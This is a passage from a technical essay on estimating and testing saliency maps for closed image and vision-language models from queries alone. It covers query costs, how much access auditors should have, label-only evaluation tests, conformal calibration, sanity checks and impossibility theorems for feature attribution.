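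Rate limits depend on the account. OpenAI counts image tokens towards a limit on tokens per minute, and Anthropic has three standard tiers of limits. At a million tokens per minute, 5,000 of the larger images would take about 6 minutes on the OpenAI model, and 50,000 would take about an hour. At 1,000 requests per minute, 50,000 images would take at least 50 minutes, whatever their size.

An estimate at the label boundary with a similarity of 54% takes 100,000 queries for a 224 by 224 photograph. That costs $25.60 in image tokens on Opus 5.5, so money is not the main obstacle for a small image. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has 21 times as many pixel values, so the same similarity takes 21 times as many queries. Each query also costs 21 times as much, which raises the total to about $11,400. The cost of a pixel-level map grows with the square of the number of pixels, which is a strong reason to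 shrink the image or use coarse noise.

### What access should auditors have?

A company that runs a model can compute the gradient exactly in one backward pass, while an outside auditor who pays for 50,000 queries gets only a worse estimate of it. This waste is part of a wider dispute about how much access auditors should have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients, they can run stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The paper also argues that auditors should see information about how the developer trained and deployed the model, and it discusses safeguards for providing all this without leaking the model.

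*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum for audits. It argues that such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. It leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

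*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong a claim for saliency maps. It is reasonable for the system's answers, provided that the auditor tests the same version and settings that the public uses. But a saliency map is estimated from those answers, and it can be wrong even if every answer is genuine.

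Some official bodies can get more access than ordinary customers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force the same month, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through its API or by other technical means, including source code. Early access doesn't by itself provide gradients. The Commission could obtain them by using its power to request access, but independent researchers don't have that power.

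For saliency maps, the useful forms of access are narrower than the full white-box access in this debate.

| Added access | Work it removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores or token log probabilities | Building a surrogate loss | Estimating the gradient |
| A fixed model version with repeatable answers | Repeating queries and watching for updates | Estimating the gradient |
| Input as exact numbers at the model's own resolution | Correcting for rounding, compression and resizing | Estimating the gradient |
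| The gradient of a chosen answer's score | All estimation from queries | Choosing the answer, the baseline image and the map method |
| The model's weights | All estimation from queries | The same choices, plus running the model |
| Fine-tuning through the provider's service | None of it | All of it |

A provider could supply the gradient without sharing the weights. The auditor would send an image and the answer to explain, and the provider would run one backward pass and return the gradient. Integrated gradients with 50 path steps would take 50 requests instead of 50,000 queries. Exact gradients also make it easier to construct adversarial examples, so a provider could limit the service to vetted auditors or return only one value per patch. Per-patch values would hide the pixel-level pattern an attacker needs but still show whether the answer depends on the goldfish or the bowl.

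## How can a map be checked when no score is visible?

The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability as they disappear. A user who sees only labels can instead plot 1 when the model returns the original label, such as "goldfish", and 0 when it returns any other. This plot doesn't show how the model's confidence fell before the label changed. If the label changes only once, the area under the plot is the share of pixels removed before the change.

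### Measurements that need only labels

This removal share can replace the deletion score, and lower is better. Similarly, the kept share can replace the insertion score. The user adds pixels to a blank image, most important first, and records how much of the photograph is visible when "goldfish" appears. ReX's region sizes measure the same thing. With many photographs, the user can also fix the visible area, at 10% for example, and calculate a keep rate, which is how often the classifier still returns the original label.

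In this example, a goldfish photograph is divided into 16 patches, with the head in one and the tail in another. The either-part classifier outputs "goldfish" if the head or the tail is visible, and the both-parts classifier does so only if both are visible. The table gives the removal share and then the kept share for three orderings of the patches.

| Order of the patches | Either-part classifier | Both-parts classifier |
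|---|---|---|
| Head, tail, background | 12.5% / 6.25% | 6.25% / 12.5% |
| Head, background, tail | 100% / 6.25% | 6.25% / 100% |
| Random, on average | 71% / 35% | 35% / 71% |

The map in the second row misses the tail. This mistake shows up only in the removal share for the either-part classifier and only in the kept share for the both-parts classifier. The user doesn't know which kind of classifier the service uses, so measuring both shares is worthwhile.

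Labels can also change back as more pixels disappear. A binary search could miss this, so removing 1% of the pixels at a time and recording both the first and last change is safer. This takes about 100 queries. Averaging the 0/1 plots of many photographs restores a gradual curve, which shows the share of photographs that still have their label at each step. The user should also query the blank image, because if the model labels it "goldfish", the kept share is zero for every map.

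With text, the user needs a rule for when an answer counts as unchanged. A one-word reply in a fixed format makes this easy.

### Setting the keep rate in advance

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past examples to set an error rate for new ones. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) applies it to saliency maps. For each calibration image, the method hides the pixels whose saliency is below a threshold and finds the highest threshold at which the visible pixels still produce the original label. It then picks one threshold low enough for about 95% of the calibration images and uses it on new images.

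The calibration step needs only the top label, although all the maps that Alkhatib and Lowry tested came from gradients or scores. They compared five ways of making maps for ResNet50 classifiers. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to estimate Shapley values quickly, usually needed the smallest regions. The table gives the average area of FastSHAP's regions and the measured keep rate for a target of 95%.

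| Photographs | Regions made of segments | Regions made of single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 24.4% of the image / 93.0% kept | 30.2% / 86.9% |
| Dogs and Cats | 36.1% / 94.9% | 18.9% / 88.7% |
| Imagenette | 36.7% / 96.0% | 37.4% / 84.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 56.6% / 90.5% | 82.3% / 87.6% |
| Flowers 102 | 94.8% / 92.7% | 99.6% / 98.1% |

Most of these keep rates miss the target, and chance can't explain the largest differences. Animals 10 had 1,336 calibration images and 3,900 test images, so random variation should be less than one percentage point, but the single-pixel rate is eight points too low. A gap in the proof probably accounts for much of this. The proof assumes that lowering the threshold is always safe because it reveals more of the picture, but the extra pixels can change the label again, for example by revealing a second object.

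A small change closes the gap. For calibration image $i$, let $A_i$ be the smallest share of top-ranked pixels such that this share and every larger share tested keep the label. With $k$ calibration images and an allowed error rate $\epsilon$, sort the values of $A_i$ and choose the one in position

$$r = \lceil (1-\epsilon)(k+1) \rceil$$

With 199 calibration images and a target of 95%, the share to show is the 190th smallest. Showing this share of a new image has at least a 95% chance of keeping its label, if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images and the model hasn't changed. Using shares also avoids comparing raw map values between images, which may be on different scales. Testing every percentage from 1 to 99 on 199 images takes 19,701 queries, and making the maps with ReX would take about 400,000 more.

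The guarantee is an average over images, so a keep rate of 99% on nine tenths of the photographs and 59% on the rest would satisfy it. A high keep rate also doesn't show that the map is good, because a random map can reach it by revealing nearly the whole image. The Kernel SHAP regions for Animals 10 kept the label 95.7% of the time but covered 94.5% of the image on average. At the same keep rate, a smaller region therefore indicates a better map.

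### Hiding the scores of an open model

The most direct way to test an adaptation is on a model whose gradients the tester can read. The tester gives the adaptation only the model's labels or text, then compares the resulting map with one made from the true gradient.

A low similarity in this test has two possible causes. The estimate may need more queries, or it may be approaching the wrong target, such as the direction of a distant decision boundary. If $\hat g$ is the estimate, $\bar g$ the value it would reach with unlimited queries and $g$ the true gradient, then in an image with many pixels

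$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \cos(\hat g, \bar g)\,\cos(\bar g, g)$$

Suppose a map estimated from 10,000 labels at the boundary has a similarity of 0.12 to the gradient of the score at the original photograph. Sampling error alone would have limited the similarity to 0.20, so the second factor is about 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. More queries could raise the similarity to at most about 0.6.

The evidence from this kind of test is uneven. The table lists the closest experiment for each adaptation covered so far.

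| What the method sees | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier's scores | Zhang and colleagues compared estimates with backpropagation | Similarity of 20.5% after 100,000 queries with full-image noise |
| Bare labels | Liu and colleagues compared their starting sign pattern with the true signs | Better than random patterns, but this is the start of an attack and not a map |
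| Labels with WordNet distance | Zhang and colleagues attacked Google's service | Success at fooling the service, with no true gradient to compare |
| Text about a text | Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared text-only rankings with rankings from log probabilities | BERTScore came closest, but the rankings differed |
| Text about an image | Zhang and colleagues judged GPT-Vision maps by eye | No true gradient to compare |

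Only the first and fourth rows are real hidden-score tests, and the fourth involves no images or gradients. WordNet distance and sentence similarity therefore lack the evidence that would matter most for saliency maps. Such a test would not be expensive, because an open model on the tester's own computer can answer 100,000 queries without charge.

A test shouldn't report only similarity to the gradient, since Zhang and colleagues' estimated maps scored better than the true ones on deletion despite low similarity. A tester could also measure the removal share and kept share of both maps, using the same labels. Tests of ReX need these measurements anyway, because ReX looks for a sufficient region and its maps need not match a gradient.

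### Tests on the closed model itself

A good result on an open model may not carry over to the service, but some checks need only the service's answers. The simplest is to make the map again with fresh random noise. If each estimate has a similarity $c$ to the map that unlimited queries would give, two independent estimates have a similarity of about $c^2$ to each other. At a flat boundary, 10,000 labels give $c \approx 0.20$, so two runs should have a similarity of about 0.04, which is about 16 times the typical similarity of two random patterns with 150,528 values. After 1,000 labels, the expected similarity is 0.004, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

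The comparison has to use the signed values. Many heatmaps show absolute values, but comparing those gives two maps of pure noise a similarity of about 0.64.

Fresh noise can also test whether the map predicts new labels. At a boundary image, a noise pattern that points the same way as the map should tend to keep the label, and one that points the opposite way should tend to change it. A map with a similarity of 0.20 should predict 56% of new labels correctly, and 1,000 new queries are enough to detect this small advantage over chance. Unlike agreement between two runs, this test can also detect a map that repeats the same mistake every time.

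A user who has saved the model's answers can recompute the map with a different surrogate loss without querying the model again. Suppose a map based on WordNet distance marks the trees behind a deer, but a map based only on whether the label stayed the same does not. The trees then appear in the first map partly because of how WordNet arranges the labels. If both maps mark the deer's antlers, the antlers matter under either loss.

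The user can also change the target label, but the result is easy to misread when the classifier returns only labels. If the noisy copies produce only "goldfish" and "tench", the signed map for "tench" is exactly the negative of the map for "goldfish", so the two heatmaps are expected to be identical when they show absolute values. A target that never appears, such as "bicycle", gives a blank map once the mean is subtracted. The test is more useful for text, where the similarity to an unrelated sentence can still vary with wording. If the map for that sentence marks the same pixels as the original map, those pixels probably affect the phrasing.

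### Planting a cue

A planted cue is a mark that the tester adds to an image because its effect on the model is known. Suppose that pasting a patterned strip onto the goldfish photograph changes the label to "tench", but pasting a plain grey strip in the same place does not. Both strips hide part of the fish, so the pattern is responsible for the new label, and a map for "tench" should mark it.

Gradient maps need one more step, since a strong cue can move the image far from the boundary and leave the map blank. The user can make the strip more transparent until the label is about to change back. Making it slightly stronger now favours "tench", so the map for "tench" should be positive along that change:

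$$\sum_{i \in \text{strip}} \hat g_i\,(s_i - x_i) > 0$$

Here $s_i$ is the value of a pixel in the strip and $x_i$ is the value of the photograph's pixel underneath. A noisy estimate can make the sum positive by chance, so the test should cover several strips and photographs.

A tester with an open model can train it to depend on the cue. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) trained small networks to detect a checkerboard among squares with other patterns. They used these networks to test WaFR, which masks regions and subdivides those that change the score. The highest point of WaFR's map fell on the checkerboard at least 99.5% of the time, even in images 8,192 pixels wide. With the same number of queries, the figure for RISE at that size was 25%.

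Success with a planted cue may not extend to natural evidence. On crops of tissue slides with annotated tumours, the highest point on WaFR's map fell on a tumour only 52–64% of the time. Part of this drop could come from the classifier using other tissue, so the drop isn't an exact measure of WaFR's error. Similarly, Fel found that saliency maps helped real users identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. Danese and colleagues used raw scores throughout, so a label-only version of their checkerboard test would show how much hiding the scores degrades the maps.

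### Randomising the model

A map that would look the same for an untrained network can't explain what the trained one learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, barely changed when the higher layers were randomized. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

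Researchers have since disputed how much the test can establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the tasks rather than the methods. If the object is the only structure in the picture, faithful maps of different models can look similar. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative noise can pass the test easily, because noise also changes between runs. They also showed that signals from the lower layers tend to survive when only the layers above are random, so even a faithful map shouldn't change completely. The test is therefore better for casting doubt on a method than for ranking methods.

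In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a link between gradient times input and all methods that satisfy three common axioms. They argue that these methods might share a weakness of gradient times input, its tendency to act as an edge detector.

Users can't change the weights of a closed service, so they can't run the weight-randomisation test on it. They can run the label-only procedure on an open network before and after randomising its weights, which checks the procedure but not the closed model.

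For maps made from random noise or random masks, shuffling the saved answers can partly make up for the missing score. The user assigns each answer to a randomly chosen query and recomputes the map. This keeps the number of "goldfish" answers the same but breaks their connection to the pixels. If the real map's values are no larger overall than those of the shuffled maps, the real map contains no detectable signal. Shuffling also shows which patterns come from the procedure itself rather than from the answers. For example, GEEX multiplies its estimate by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so with a black baseline even a shuffled map is faint where the photograph is dark and can show the photograph's outlines. Shuffling doesn't work for ReX, because each query depends on earlier answers.

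### How a poor map can get a good score

Judging a map by the same surrogate loss used to make it is circular. A map made from sentence similarity may mark the pixels that change the model's phrasing, and removing those pixels will then change the similarity greatly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found this pattern when they compared scalarizers. For the photograph of two cars, a user could make the map with BERTScore and test it by asking the model for one word, "left" or "right".

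A check can be circular even when it uses only labels. ReX selects a region because the classifier still gives the same label when the rest of the image is replaced with a certain fill, so repeating that test with the same fill provides no evidence that the map is right. The user can instead repeat it with a blurred background or parts of other photographs.

A map's overlap with the labelled object is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the map marks what the classifier used. If a classifier recognizes a goldfish by its bowl, a faithful map will mark the bowl and get a low score. PixelSHAP's benchmark has this problem. Danese and colleagues warn that an annotated region need not contain all the evidence a classifier uses.

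One of their controls is a blob in the centre of the image, made without querying the model. On the tissue crops, it scored 0.681 for ranking tumour pixels above nearby ones, where guessing gives 0.5, and WaFR scored 0.684. On VisA, a set of industrial photographs with marked defects, the blob scored 0.688 and LIME scored 0.656. Any test of overlap should therefore include such a control.

Two measures of overlap can give the same map very different scores. RISE scored 0.923 for ranking on VisA, one of the best results, but only 2.1% of its map's positive values fell inside the boxes around the defects. The positive values that RISE gives to irrelevant pixels don't affect the ranking, but they add up over a large background.

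A third kind of error occurs when masked images look unlike anything the model was trained on. This alone can change the label, even if the missing pixels carried no evidence. Danese and colleagues' deletion results for the VGG16 network suggest how large this effect can be. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.090, which was lower, and therefore better, than 11 of the 13 methods based on masking, including RISE at 0.115 and LIME at 0.111. Scattered holes probably disturb the network more than a single hole of the same total area. The random order did worst on insertion, so the two scores together would have shown that it was a poor ranking.

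Users of a closed service can cover each region in turn and compare the result with covering other regions of the same shape and size elsewhere in the photograph. If covering the fish changes the label and covering equal areas of water doesn't, the hole alone isn't responsible for the change. Retraining the classifier on masked images would make such images familiar to it, but these users can't retrain it, and the result would be a different classifier. The fill colour also matters. When Danese and colleagues replaced grey with local average colours, the share of WaFR's positive values inside the defect boxes on VisA rose by 9.3 percentage points.

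### The impossibility result

Even an exact map can mislead a reader who draws the wrong kind of conclusion from it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves. Linearity means that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

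A single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let its brightness be 0.8, and let the baseline be black. Model A's score equals the brightness. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and then falls in a straight line, reaching 0.8 at a brightness of 0.8. Completeness forces any method to give the pixel 0.8 in both models:

$$S_A(0.8) - S_A(0) = S_B(0.8) - S_B(0) = 0.8$$

But brightening the pixel raises the score of A and lowers the score of B, and someone who sees only the value 0.8 can't tell which will happen. The plain gradient distinguishes the two, because it is 1 for A and about −0.67 for B. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient for tiny changes, though the gradient can't be used to predict the effect of a large change. Sending the image with the pixel's brightness set to 0.9 also distinguishes them, because A then scores 0.9 and B about 0.73.

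The theorem applies to model classes flexible enough to contain pairs like A and B, and neural networks easily are. It covers common questions, such as how the model behaves close to a given image, but it doesn't imply that integrated gradients fails on every network or every question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying the model repeatedly to find out.

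The result covers integrated gradients computed from exact scores and the Shapley values that Kernel SHAP, GEFA and PixelSHAP estimate. It doesn't cover boundary gradients, RISE, anchors or ReX, because their values don't have to add up to a score difference, though these methods could still fail for other reasons. It is less clear whether the result covers integrated gradients on a smoothed label probability. That method is complete and linear, but the smoothing noise limits how sharply the probability can bend, so the proof may not hold for changes much smaller than the noise.

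A formal rebuttal doesn't seem to have appeared. Researchers have mostly responded by giving up one of the assumptions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau come closest to a direct reply. They show that for a smooth model, any linear method that is complete and ignores irrelevant pixels equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder has a size of at most

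$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $M$ measures how strongly the model curves and $L$ how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. For a 224 by 224 photograph, $d/2$ is 75,264, so the bound says little unless the model is almost linear.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, choose an attribution for each, and add these up to get attributions for whole models. Each attribution is then a weighted average of the model's outputs, with weights that can be negative. The likelihood-ratio estimator has the same form, with the noise as its weights, so it fits the framework even though its values don't add up to the score. But many choices of weights fit the framework, and fitting it doesn't make a map faithful.

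*Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for designing an attribution method with neither property. The theorem doesn't apply to such a method, but only experiments can show whether it does better. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, which it calls bleaker because linear attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. This positive result favours scoring the goldfish's head as one region over scoring its pixels separately, although the proof covers simple functions and not image classifiers.

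*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank them differently. This result matters most for substitute models, because two substitutes that match the closed model's labels equally well can still rank the fish and the bowl in opposite orders.
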